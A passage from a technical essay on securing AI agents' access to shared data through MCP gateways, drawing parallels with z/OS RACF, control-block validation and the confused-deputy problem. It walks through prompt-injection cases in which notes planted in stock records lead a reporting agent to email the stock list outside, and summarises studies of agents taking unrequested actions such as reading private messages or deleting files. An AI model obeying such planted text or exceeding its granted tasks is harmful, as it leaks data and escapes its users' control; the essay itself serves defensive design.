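All this makes the gateway more attractive to attackers. In Red Hat's sample configuration, the gateway signs in to Vault with a single token and looks up each key by user name and server name. Unless Vault restricts that token further, whoever steals it can collect every user's stored keys. The gateway's credential for exchanging tokens is less dangerous if stolen, because each exchange also requires a user's own token. This is a good reason to use exchanged tokens wherever a server accepts them and to keep few fixed keys.

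Software in the middle can also be attacked from both sides. CVE-2025-6514 was a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents on a user's computer to remote MCP servers. While the user was signing in, a malicious server could send a crafted web address that made mcp-remote run commands on the computer. That flaw exposed one user's machine at a time, but a similar flaw in a gateway that holds a whole company's credentials could expose all of them. A gateway therefore has to treat replies from tool servers as untrusted input too.

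A shared server can also fail without an attack. Every program that uses RLS on a system depends on that system's SMSVSAM server, and according to Bohling, the usual remedy when the server runs out of memory is to restart it. If a gateway stops, its agents should stop too, because letting them access the database directly until it recovers would give them the password the gateway was meant to keep from them.

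An installation can limit the loss by running more than one gateway. The warehouse could put `send_email` behind a second gateway with its own credentials and allow the stock-file gateway to connect only to the database. Someone who broke into the stock-file gateway could still read or alter the records, but would need another way to send them outside the warehouse. The warehouse would have a second service to patch and monitor, which is easier to justify for email than for a tool that only looks up part numbers.

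## Authorise access at opening and issue a handle callers cannot forge

When agents can reach the stock file only through the layer, the layer must check who is making each request and what that caller may do. z/OS does most of this checking once, when a program opens a data set, and records the result where the program cannot change it.

### What happens at OPEN

Suppose a clerk's program tries to open the stock file for update. OPEN acts as the *resource manager*, IBM's term for the software that controls a protected resource. Before granting access, it sends RACF a RACROUTE REQUEST=AUTH request. According to IBM's *RACROUTE REQUEST=AUTH*, the answer depends on who the user is and whether that user has enough authority over the resource. A clerk who may only read the stock file cannot open it for update.

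RACF supplies the answer, and the resource manager acts on it. IBM lists three possible answers: the user is authorised, the user is not authorised, or the resource is not protected. RACF normally gives the third answer when the resource has no profile, which is RACF's term for a rule about who may use a resource. Most resource managers then allow the request. An installation can set the PROTECTALL(FAILURES) option to make RACF refuse access to any data set without a profile.

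A layer for agents should refuse by default in the same way. If an administrator adds an export tool and forgets to write a rule for it, an agent that lists the available tools may be the first to find it.

When RACF approves the request, OPEN builds the data extent block (DEB), the read-only table of track limits, but the DEB's address is stored in the program's own control block, where the program can overwrite it.

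### Counterfeit control blocks

A hostile program could build a false DEB in its own memory, give it wider limits, and point the system to it. IBM's *User-supplied addresses for protected control blocks* explains that if the system accepted the false block, the program might escape a restriction such as read-only access, or even take over the machine. A takeover would be possible because some control blocks contain the addresses of routines that run in supervisor state, and a false block could point to the attacker's code instead.

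IBM's general rule is that the system should not accept the address of a protected control block from a user. It makes an exception where a program has several similar resources, such as a dozen open data sets, and has to indicate which one it means. The system must then verify three things about the block at that address:

1. The system created it, and it is protected from the user.
2. It is the right type of block.
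3. The system created it for the *job step* that supplied the address, a job step being one program's run within a batch job.

When OPEN builds a DEB, it adds the DEB's address to a DEB table. Only authorised programs can add entries, the table lists only DEBs, and the system finds the table through a protected block that belongs to the job step. Any address in the table therefore satisfies all three conditions. System routines use a service called DEBCHK to check that an address is in the table and that the DEB points back to the control block the program is using.

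This protection does not rely on secrecy. A program can know the address of every DEB on the machine and gain no access from it, because the system only looks the address up.

Another routine running at the same time could change the program's control block just after DEBCHK has approved it. IBM's *Ensuring Data Security by Validating the Data Extent Block (DEBCHK macro)* (2014) says system routines should hold a lock in this situation and use the address that DEBCHK returns instead of reading it again from the control block. A gateway should likewise act on its own copy of the request it verified and never go back to the agent for a second one.

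### A handle for the returns agent

The same design works for the stock file. Suppose a clerk asks the returns agent to put three of part P-100 back into stock.

1. The agent signs in to the layer under its own identity, with proof that it is acting for the clerk.
2. It requests permission to update P-100. The layer checks that the clerk may update stock records and that the returns agent may do so too.
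3. The layer adds a row to a table in its own memory. The row names the agent, the clerk, the record, the permitted operations and an expiry time fifteen minutes away. The layer sends the agent a long random number as a handle for that row.
4. With each `read_record` or `update_record` call, the agent sends the handle and its own credential. The layer finds the row, compares it with the credential and the request, and then either acts or refuses.

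The handle contains no permissions, so the agent has nothing to edit. IBM's three conditions carry over as follows.

| Condition for a control block | Condition for a stock-file handle | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The system created it | The layer issued it and still has the row | An agent invents a handle with wider permissions |
| It is the right type | It belongs to a stock-file grant | An agent uses a handle for an email draft to open a record |
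| It belongs to this job step | It belongs to this agent, acting for this user | The ordering agent uses the returns agent's handle to raise a quantity |

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* already covers part of this design. It says that servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends random handles that expire, and storing each one under the user's verified identity so that the server can reject it if anyone else presents it. For the warehouse, the row has to name the agent as well as the user, because if one clerk runs both the ordering agent and the returns agent, both act under the same user ID.

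An MCP handle also passes through the language model. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because the model can combine handles from several tools and pass them from one step to the next. But the model can also copy the wrong handle, or a malicious note can cause it to do so. If the returns agent has valid handles for P-100 and P-101 and uses the wrong one, the request passes every check in the table. The layer can reduce this risk by issuing few handles at a time and closing each one when its task ends.

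The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. The system would validate the identity and the evidence at every critical operation. This would detect an altered agent, but not one that has just read a malicious note, because the note doesn't change the agent's code or model.

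### Authorisation in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its authorisation rules on OAuth, a widely used standard in which an *authorisation server* issues tokens that grant access to other services. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) describes the sequence for servers reached over the web. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns directions for finding its authorisation server. The client then opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. Once the user approves, the client receives a code and exchanges it for an access token.

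Several requirements limit where the token works:

- The client must name the MCP server it wants to use when it requests a token.
- The MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it.
- The client must send the token with every web request.
- If the MCP server calls another service, it must use a separate token for that service and must not pass on the one it received.

The last rule appears in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), which also recommends short-lived tokens. The protocol's July revision added protection against mix-ups between authorisation servers. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that one client may deal with many MCP servers, each with its own authorisation server. If a reply names the authorisation server that issued it, the client must now check that name against the one it expected.

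These rules leave many decisions to the installation. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output take their credentials from the environment. MCP also does not define how an authorisation server decides what to grant. Permissions in a token are called *scopes*, and the specification's example, `files:read`, does not identify a particular file. A server may choose the scope it requires based on the arguments of a call, so the warehouse could define a scope for P-100, but it would have to write and enforce the rule itself.

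### Checking once or on every call

A batch program that reads a million records needs only one decision from RACF, because later requests rely on the DEB. But if an administrator withdraws the clerk's permission while the program has the data set open, the DEB is still in the table, so DEBCHK would still approve it. The change would presumably take effect only at the next OPEN, unless an operator also stopped the program.

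MCP servers check a token on every request, but they do not always check the user's current permissions. Many tokens are signed documents that contain a list of permissions and an expiry time. A server can verify the signature and expiry time without contacting another system, so it may keep accepting a token after an administrator has withdrawn the permissions listed in it.

Suppose the returns agent starts posting 600 returned items at 2:00, one per second, and the manager withdraws its permission at 2:03, after 180 have posted. If the agent's token lasts an hour, the other 420 go through as well. If the agent began at 2:00 with a five-minute token and cannot renew it, another 120 go through. If the layer instead looks up the grant in its own table on each call, and the manager's change deletes the row, the agent's next call fails.

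Looking up the grant is the better choice for agents, because people often discover a misbehaving agent while it is still working. However, every copy of the gateway would need an up-to-date table of grants, which is the kind of shared state that MCP's July revision removed. A compromise is to accept short-lived tokens for harmless reads and consult the table before updates and outgoing email. In either case, someone has to deal with the 180 items already posted.

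Short expiry times also give less protection if the agent can renew its access. OAuth's *refresh tokens* let a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. They suit tasks that run for hours, but whoever withdraws an agent's access has to cancel its refresh token too.

Agents can also gain permissions during a task. When a token lacks a scope, the MCP server should refuse the call and name the required scope. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with that scope added to those it requested before. This prevents the client from losing access it still needs, but the agent's authority tends to grow as the task goes on. The agent also learns from the refusal which permission to request. If the reporting agent follows a malicious note's instructions to change a quantity, the user may see a request for update permission in the middle of a routine report and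 approve it.

Asking the user for permission protects less the more often it happens. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. The authorisation server should therefore set a fixed upper limit on each agent's permissions, so that the reporting agent never receives permission to update the file, even if the user approves it.

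### Privileged routines and the confused deputy

A check on the caller can also fail when the immediate caller is acting for somebody else. z/OS programs request many system services through supervisor calls (SVCs), and one SVC routine may call another. IBM's *SVC routines calling SVC routines* describes how an ordinary program can call routine A with data that A then passes to routine B. B skips some of its checks because A is part of the system. If the program had called B directly, B would have treated it as unauthorised and run every check.

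For example, the program might give an address in protected memory as the place to put a result, and B, running with system privileges, would write there.

It is usually impractical for A to check the data first, because the unauthorised program may be able to change it afterwards. IBM's general solution is for A to signal to B that it is acting for an unauthorised program and using that program's data. In practice, most routines like B decide whether to check by looking at their caller's storage protection key, so most routines like A switch to the key of the program that called them before they call B. B then makes its normal checks.

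Norm Hardy named the wider problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights, which allowed the write.

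IBM's remedy would have stopped this if the compiler had switched to the user's authority before writing the debugging output, but it would then have had to switch back to write its statistics. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have supplied one for the billing file. The compiler would not have had to keep track of whose authority to use at each moment.

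Storage keys also identify callers only coarsely. Ordinary programs share the same keys, so switching keys removes routine A's special power over memory but doesn't identify the user who made the request. A gateway must identify the calling agent, because the returns agent and the reporting agent have different rights even though they are equally unprivileged.

### Gateways and agents as deputies

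A gateway that holds the database password is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Suppose the returns agent has a grant for P-100 but sends an update for P-200. The database lets the gateway change any record, so it would accept the update, and only the gateway's check can stop it.

Forwarding the agent's token to the database would be the closest equivalent to adopting the caller's key. MCP prohibits forwarding because the receiving service could reuse the token elsewhere, which routine B cannot do with its caller's storage key. Forwarding also makes logs misleading, because a request can appear to come from someone other than the server that sent it.

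MCP does not specify how the separate token should represent the original user. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) reports that companies are improvising this, and that developers have an open request for explicit support for tokens issued on a user's behalf. A server that receives an exchanged token, as with Red Hat's gateway, can catch some of the gateway's mistakes if it also checks the user's own permissions. A server that accepts only a fixed key does not provide this second check.

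MCP's security guide describes another way to confuse a gateway, which exploits consent the user gave earlier. Suppose a gateway connects many client programs to an outside email provider and uses one fixed client ID for all of them. A user approves the gateway once, and the provider records the approval in a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker then registers a new client with the gateway and sends the user a link. When the user follows it, the cookie causes the provider to skip the consent page. The resulting authorisation code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and acts as the user.

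The provider cannot prevent this because every client appears to it as the same gateway, so the gateway must keep its own list of the clients each user has approved and ask the user about any new client before contacting the provider. MCP has deprecated the registration method that the attack relies on, but gateways that still support it remain vulnerable.

An agent acts as a deputy when it works for another agent. Suppose the ordering agent may only reduce quantities, and it asks the returns agent to record a return of 20 units of P-100 that nobody has sent back. The returns agent has a valid identity and can get a valid handle, so a layer that checks only the immediate caller would accept the update. The layer should require the request to name both agents and allow only what both may do. It would then refuse the false return, because the ordering agent may not increase quantities.

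The method is harder to apply to agents than to system routines. Routine A switches keys because a programmer programmed it to. A language model handling requests from several agents may attribute an update to the wrong one, or a malicious message may cause it to omit the requester. The software that delivers messages between agents should therefore attach the requester's identity in a form the model cannot edit. NIST's post mentions the Transaction Tokens specification, whose developers are looking at ways to carry this information along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows at each step.

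Allowing only what both agents may do also blocks some useful work. One reason to have a separate returns agent is that other agents can ask it to do things they cannot do themselves. If the ordering agent needs to reverse an order it placed by mistake, the warehouse could write an exception that lets it request a return of up to the quantity it ordered.

Delegation rules would not have stopped the theft of the stock list, because the customer who wrote the note never called the layer. The theft would have failed if the agent's grant had let it send email only to the manager's address. The layer could also withdraw the email tool once the agent has read text from customers.

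### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has spent much of 2026 on these questions but has not yet produced a practice guide for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside an organisation. They asked for comments on whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent, how an administrator can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how a system should handle authority that one party delegates to another. The stock file raises the same problems. They left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

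The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, which informed Galluzzo's August blog post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Galluzzo criticises the common practice of giving agents a person's password, and argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Galluzzo considers existing standards a sound foundation, but concedes that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential.

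In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. A second blog post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), now offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. For now, an installation can work from general advice and established standards, but NIST has not yet published a worked example of the kind the project intends to build.

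### Agents that use real data sets

IBM already lets agents work with data sets through MCP. *What's New in RSEAPI 1.2.5* (McKnight, 2026) announced in June that IBM's interface for remote access to z/OS now has built-in MCP tools. Agents can use them to manage data sets, submit jobs and run UNIX commands, with no extra server to install. IBM's Z Open Editor, a code editor extension for mainframe developers, also has MCP tools for data sets. z/OS Connect, which makes mainframe programs available as web services, can offer those services to agents as tools from version 3.0.98 (IBM Community, 2025).

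Agents can also reach mainframes through Zowe, an open-source project for working with mainframes from other computers. The Open Mainframe Project, which hosts Zowe, describes agents that use MCP tools built on Zowe's command-line program to list data sets and submit jobs.

RACF grants or denies access based on a user ID, so an agent's access depends on which ID its tools sign in with. The login tool listed in IBM's *MCP tools* obtains a token through the connection profile set in the developer's editor. RACF therefore probably checks the developer's own ID and lets the agent do whatever the developer may do. A community-built server, *mainframe-mcp-server MCP server*, takes a user name and a password or token from its configuration, so all agents sharing one copy of it would presumably act under one ID.

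It is less clear which ID applies to the tools built into RSEAPI. An installation can find out by having an agent request a harmless data set that its user is not allowed to read, then checking the user ID in RACF's refusal message.

If the agent uses the developer's user ID, RACF still stops it from opening data sets that the developer could not open. But RACF cannot then give the agent less access than the developer, and a log entry with only the user ID does not show which of them deleted a data set. IBM's *Agent Mode* warns that the AI can create or delete data sets, and that the owners of the language model collect the content the AI loads from z/OS.

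It is safer to give each agent its own RACF user ID, with access only to the data sets its task requires. The installation would still need to record elsewhere which person the agent was working for. It should also treat permission to submit jobs as much broader than permission to read a data set. An agent that can submit a job can run IDCAMS, or any other program open to its user ID, and so bypass limits enforced only by the data-set tools.

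## Check each request before it runs

The returns agent can hold a valid handle for P-100 and still ask the layer to set the quantity to minus five. The handle shows only who is calling and which record the call may change, so the layer must check the rest of the request separately. z/OS has the same problem whenever a privileged routine works for an ordinary program, and IBM has published rules for writing such routines since the 1970s.

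### IBM's rules for privileged code

A privileged routine can write almost anywhere in memory, while its caller supplies many of the addresses and values it works with. Schmitz (2013), in *Coding for System Integrity in z/OS for ISVs*, gives software vendors a set of guidelines for this situation, and Schmitz's 2003 talk on the same subject has more detail on some of them. Four carry over to agents:

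1. **Use the caller's storage only with the caller's key.** The hardware then rejects any address that the caller could not have used itself. IBM's *OS/VS2 System Programming Library* (1977) adds that the caller must have access to the entire area, so checking where it starts is not enough.
2. **Test the values.** The 2003 talk lists zero, negative numbers and numbers that are too small or too large, and requires values to be consistent with each other. In one faulty example, a program with room for 100 characters copies in an argument of any length.
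3. **Copy values to protected storage where possible.** The caller then cannot change them while the routine is working.
4. **Offer no service that confers privilege.** Schmitz's bad example is a routine that authorises any caller whose code appears to be in the system's shared program area. An attacker has many ways to misuse it.

For agents, a service that confers privilege might be a tool that adds an address to the list of permitted email recipients, or one that runs any command with the gateway's credentials. An agent can use such a tool to get around every other rule, however carefully the layer checks the tool's arguments.

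### The gap between check and use

A check does little good if the caller can change the request afterwards. In an example from Schmitz's 2003 talk, a routine copies a caller's parameters into protected memory. The first field gives their total length. The routine reads that field, reserves enough protected memory and makes the copy. When it finishes its work, it reads the length again, this time from the copy, to decide how much data to return to the caller and how much memory to free.

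Suppose the routine first reads a length of 20 bytes and reserves that much memory. Another part of the caller's program then changes the length to 200 before the routine makes its copy. The routine now relies on the copied length, so it returns an extra 180 bytes of protected memory next to the copy and frees memory that other code may be using. Copying did not prevent this because the routine had already used the original length to reserve memory. It should have read the length once, tested it and used that value throughout.

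The caller can also change what an address refers to after the routine has checked it. Schmitz describes a routine that uses the caller's key to test whether it can write a result at an address, then goes back to key 0 to calculate the result. Meanwhile, a timer routine in the caller's program frees the memory, and the system reuses the address for its own data. The privileged routine then overwrites that data. If it had written the result with the caller's key, the hardware would have checked access again during the write.

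An agent can exploit the same gap or fall into it by accident. Suppose the manager approves an email draft by its number, and the reporting agent edits the draft before sending it. The recipients then get text the manager didn't approve. The copy of the call that the layer checks and runs should therefore include the email's text, and the manager should approve that same copy.

Even an unaltered call can rely on information that has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, each with at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an agent had to read something and later act as if it were still true. One remedy was to combine the two tools into one operation, with no model step between them. In a messaging test, this cut the average gap between the read and the action from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

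Fusing and two other defences together reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence only from 12% to 8%. The automatic detector was a weak point because it judged pairs of tools by their descriptions and caught at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on this gap, the study of these defences and one showing that web pages can change between a browser agent's plan and its action.

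### A policy for one tool

The layer can test values only if it can find them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, compare a tool called `send_money`, which takes a recipient and an amount, with `run_python`, which takes any program. The two arguments to `send_money` show what the payment will do, but a layer would have to analyse the program given to `run_python` to determine its effect. A tool that accepts any database query is nearly as hard to check. Agents should therefore have narrow operations with typed arguments, such as a part number and a whole number, wherever the work allows.

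The layer must also identify each tool exactly. IBM's 1977 manual requires the system to identify a program by both its name and its library, because an impostor could have the same name. Two tool servers can each offer an `update_record`, so a policy should name both the server and the tool.

Suppose a clerk has three of part P-100 to put back, and the file shows 40. The returns agent's policy for `update_record` on the stock server might be:

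- `part` must be the part in the agent's handle.
- `quantity` must be a whole number between 1 and 10 higher than the stored quantity.
- `note` may have up to 200 characters.
- The layer refuses a call with any other argument.
- Each handle is good for one update.

| Call to `update_record` | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| part P-100, quantity 43, note "3 returned" | Allow | The quantity rises by 3 |
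| part P-100, quantity 430, note "3 returned" | Refuse | The quantity rises by 390, and the limit is 10 |
| part P-100, quantity 43, reorder level 0 | Refuse | This agent may not set the reorder level |

Without a limit on updates, an agent could reach 430 in 39 permitted steps, so that limit matters as much as the limit on quantities. The warehouse would also need a daily limit, since an agent may be able to get another handle.

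A narrower tool would be better still. With `add_returned(part, count)`, the agent supplies only the number 3, and the database adds it to the current quantity in one operation. The agent then can't get the addition wrong or overwrite a change that another agent made a moment earlier.

These checks don't catch calls that the policy permits but the user didn't want. If the agent records five returned parts instead of three, the policy allows it because five is a normal number of returns. A policy that lets the reporting agent email anyone in the company does not prevent it from sending the manager's summary to the legal department.

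### Agenra: rules with a proved core

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing such policies and a program that enforces them. The application's developer declares what each tool does, which resources it affects and how often the agent may use it. Both the user's permission list and the application's must allow each effect. If the user's list allows two emails but the application's allows only one, the program refuses the second.

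Their main example is an agent that has to send Alice the public parts of a private report in a single email. A tool called Sanitize extracts the public fields. A designated directory lookup supplies Alice's address, and the agent may not send anything until the lookup succeeds. The agent refers to each result by a handle, and the layer fetches the stored value itself, so the agent cannot submit the private report while claiming to send the public fields. Another rule requires the email body to be an output of Sanitize.

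Agenra deducts each call from the agent's allowance before the tool runs. A failed send still counts, because it may be unclear whether the message went out. If a call needs approval, a reviewer approves its exact stored values for one use. The agent needs new approval if it edits the summary, or even if it produces an identical one under a new handle.

The part that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. The proofs show, for example, that no permission exceeds its limit and that a protected call runs only with an unused approval. This code comes closer than AgentBouncer's language model to meeting Anderson's requirement that a mechanism be small enough to analyse. It is also fast, with complete workflows of three to five calls taking a median of about 1 to 3 milliseconds, including the tools.

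Proofs are also useful when someone changes a policy. Suppose an agent may delete record B once and record A once, and the layer checks these permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. Now the developer widens the first permission to cover either record. Deleting A uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B, so the same workflow fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old policy prevented.

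Agenra can certify that a change preserves every old workflow. In a test with 51 changes, it certified all 21 that preserved them all and none of the 30 that broke one. The certificate does not show that the change is safe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves every old workflow but permits a second email.

Shivakumar and colleagues state several limits:

- The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools, and they assume one call at a time.
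- The developer must describe the tools correctly. A tool that does more than its declaration admits can cause effects that the layer never checked.
- Agenra cannot work out what the user intended or supply a rule that the developer forgot.
- Nobody has yet studied how easily developers can write these policies.

The report example shows how easy it is to forget a rule. The original policy did not require the email's body to come from Sanitize, so an agent could send Alice unrelated public text. When the team replayed calls captured from live agents, that policy allowed five that it should have refused. The added rule blocks all five, but it does not check what the agent gave to Sanitize, so another rule is needed to block attacker-written text that has passed through the tool.

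In trials with live agents and no protection, the Qwen model sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks and the Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simple guard the team wrote by hand. The attacks also disrupted the agents' work. With or without a guard, Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks and Hermes 10. The trials did not show that Agenra stops more attacks than the handwritten guard, so the case for choosing it rests on its proofs and its checks of policy changes.

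### IntentFlow: comparing a call with the request

IntentFlow deals with the problem of an agent sending an email to the wrong department. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "Send the Q3 summary to my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. A check on where the address came from would accept it, because the directory is trustworthy and no attacker is involved.

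IntentFlow first uses a language model to turn the request into an *intent contract*, a list of what the user authorised, such as the action, the recipient and the file. A directory of aliases converts "my manager" into an address. When the agent proposes a call, each argument that determines whom or what the call reaches must match the contract or appear in the user's own words, and must also come from a permitted source. The rules are looser for arguments that only carry content, such as the body of an email.

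If the call passes, IntentFlow computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool name and arguments. It computes the hash again just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two hashes differ, which closes the gap that Schmitz describes.

Ameur and colleagues tested 50 ordinary tasks and 50 cases in which the agent proposed a wrong value from a trusted source. They compared IntentFlow with a check on the source alone and with a simplified version of CaMeL, an agent design that separates trusted from untrusted values. The simplified version required each value to appear word for word in the request.

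| Check | Wrong calls that ran, of 50 | Ordinary tasks that ran, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 50 | 50 |
| CaMeL-style | 0 | 34 |
| IntentFlow | 0 | 50 |

The CaMeL-style check rejected 16 ordinary tasks because the user had named a person or a service by an alias. IntentFlow resolved those aliases using a directory written by hand for the test. The researchers also supplied correct intent contracts, so the table measures how well IntentFlow compares a call with a contract, not how well a model derives the contract from a request. They did not run CaMeL's full design, so the comparison does not establish how well CaMeL itself would perform.

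In a separate test, a live model, GPT-4o mini, chose the calls. It proposed 17 corrupted calls across 110 attacks. IntentFlow stopped all 17 and let 48 of 50 ordinary tasks through. The model never proposed the corrupted call in the other 93 attacks, so those attacks didn't test whether IntentFlow could block it. Of the 17 calls, 16 came from attacks that put the instruction in one document and the false value in another.

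In the main benchmark, 24 of 200 attacks got past the contract, all by changing an email subject, an event description or the contents of a file. IntentFlow lets the agent compose such text, so a phishing message can still reach the right recipient. None of the 134 attacks on recipients, files and similar targets succeeded. IntentFlow also stopped all 34 attacks that used database queries, but a version without its query parser let 24 of them run. This is another reason to avoid free-form queries where a narrow tool would do.

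Small mistakes in the comparison can make it ineffective. An early version compared a list of recipients as one string, which let an attacker add an address to the end. The layer must check every item in a list, just as IBM's rule requires checking the entire area. The current prototype still accepts any fragment of the user's request as a permitted value, even a meaningless part of an email address.

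For the warehouse, a contract could record that the clerk asked for three units of P-100, and the layer could then refuse an update that adds five. IntentFlow's four test tools handle email, calendars, files and queries, so it has not been tested on stock quantities. The warehouse would also have to declare which arguments determine what a call affects. When Ameur and colleagues had software infer this for unfamiliar tools, it missed about a quarter of such arguments.

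### Can anyone write a complete policy?

The warehouse's agents do three fixed jobs, so a developer can list what each one needs, but a personal assistant has no fixed job. Tiffany and colleagues point out that it needs `send_money` when the user asks for a refund to a friend and must not have it when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A permanent rule has to allow `send_money` in both cases or in neither. Even where a rule can be precise, someone may have forgotten to write another. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for vetting tools, notes that rules that always give the same answer can still be wrong or incomplete.

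**The system should refuse any request that no rule allows.** Default refusal guards against forgotten rules, but it can block many harmless requests. In an IntentFlow test with 30 harmless requests to services, some of which the system could not resolve, default refusal let only 14 run. A version that allowed unresolved cases completed no more of the harmless requests and let 5 of 30 attacks through. Refusing by default was clearly the better choice in that test, but people will soon stop using an assistant that fails at half its work.

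**Write a new policy for each task.** Sapien has a language model write the policy before the agent starts. The model receives the user's request and the tools' documentation but none of the emails or web pages the agent will read, so an attacker who controls that content cannot influence the policy. For the refund, the policy would require the agent to list recent transactions first, and would then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

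Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and looked for any permitted series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of short tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of allowed tools. On the longer tasks of the Toolathlon benchmark, where the attacks misused tools that the task required, Sapien's policies ruled out 65% of attacks and the plain list 32%, for the one model that ran the full set. Sapien's agents completed nearly as many tasks as agents with no policy.

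Writing a policy took an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon, and total time rose from 548 to 679 seconds. On the short tasks, policy writing took about two-thirds of the total time. Some policies were also too strict, and others were too permissive. One blocked a legitimate task because it looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Others allowed the agent to write anywhere in a folder when the task needed one file. *Environment Steering* (2026), which also generates policies with a model, reports the same two kinds of error, even though its researchers checked the policies by hand.

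A vague request such as "Handle my inbox" leads to a vague policy that permits a great deal, because no policy writer can recover a limit that the user never expressed. Sapien makes an exception when the user asks the agent to carry out instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page. It writes part of the policy from that page, so anyone who can edit the page can widen the agent's permissions.

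**Ask a person.** In the IntentFlow test where 14 of 30 requests were completed under default refusal, referring unresolved cases to the user raised the number to 28, and no attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed that the user always answers correctly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide whether to approve each action approved 40% of those 7.

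Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since nearly a third were for one harmless phone call to confirm a flight. But about a third of the same participants also let the agent read private messages, read bank transactions or permanently delete an old timesheet, although their instructions included none of these actions.

Yan also let some participants write their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. In this group, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, though participants saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. The exact difference between groups is uncertain because the study used a simulation in which nobody could lose money or data, and Yan added later recruits only to the group that wrote rules.

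These results make IntentFlow's figures with human confirmation look optimistic. In the test with 50 wrong values from trusted sources, one version asked the user to confirm 40 of them, and the paper counts all 40 as blocked. If users approved them as often as Yan's participants approved unrequested actions, about 16 would run.

Users' reports support NIST's warning about frequent permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or under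 pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent.

The warehouse can keep such prompts rare by using fixed limits to decide routine returns and asking the manager only about calls that are both unusual and hard to reverse, such as emailing the stock list to a new address. The prompt should include the full address, the fact that the warehouse has never written to it, and a list of what the attachment contains, since the manager cannot judge the request from the words `send_email` alone.

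## Track untrusted text in shared records

An access method can ignore a record's contents, but an access layer for agents cannot, because an agent may obey text that it reads. This difference is the most serious flaw in the comparison with the mainframe.

The malicious note on P-100 could also come from a supplier. Suppose the ordering agent copies a delivery notice into the record to tell others about a delay. The notice ends with a request to email the full stock list to an outside address "to confirm the count". The ordering agent has a valid handle and the note is within the length limit, so the layer stores it. That night the reporting agent acts on the request, as it did with the customer's note.

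Storing the supplier's text unchanged makes the attack more reliable, because the instruction arrives exactly as the supplier wrote it. The instruction also reaches every agent that later reads P-100. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that one manipulation of shared memory can affect several agents and later sessions.

### Security labels on the mainframe

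The nearest mainframe precedent is RACF's *security label*, which combines a level, such as "confidential", with a set of categories, such as "purchasing". A user can read a data set only if the user's label *dominates* the data set's label, meaning that the user's level is at least as high and the user has every category that the data set has. IBM describes the same two comparisons for installations that use levels and categories without labels.

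RACF checks the labels before it checks the data set's owner or access list, so an owner cannot override a label by adding a colleague to the list. However, RACF grants a request without checking the labels if the user is marked "trusted" or "privileged", or if the request matches the installation's table of globally permitted accesses.

The user's level can also depend on where the request comes from. In IBM's example, a user with level 100 who works at a terminal with level 50 can't access anything above level 50. A layer for agents could likewise give an agent the lower of its own level and the level of the clerk it works for.

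### Secrecy or integrity

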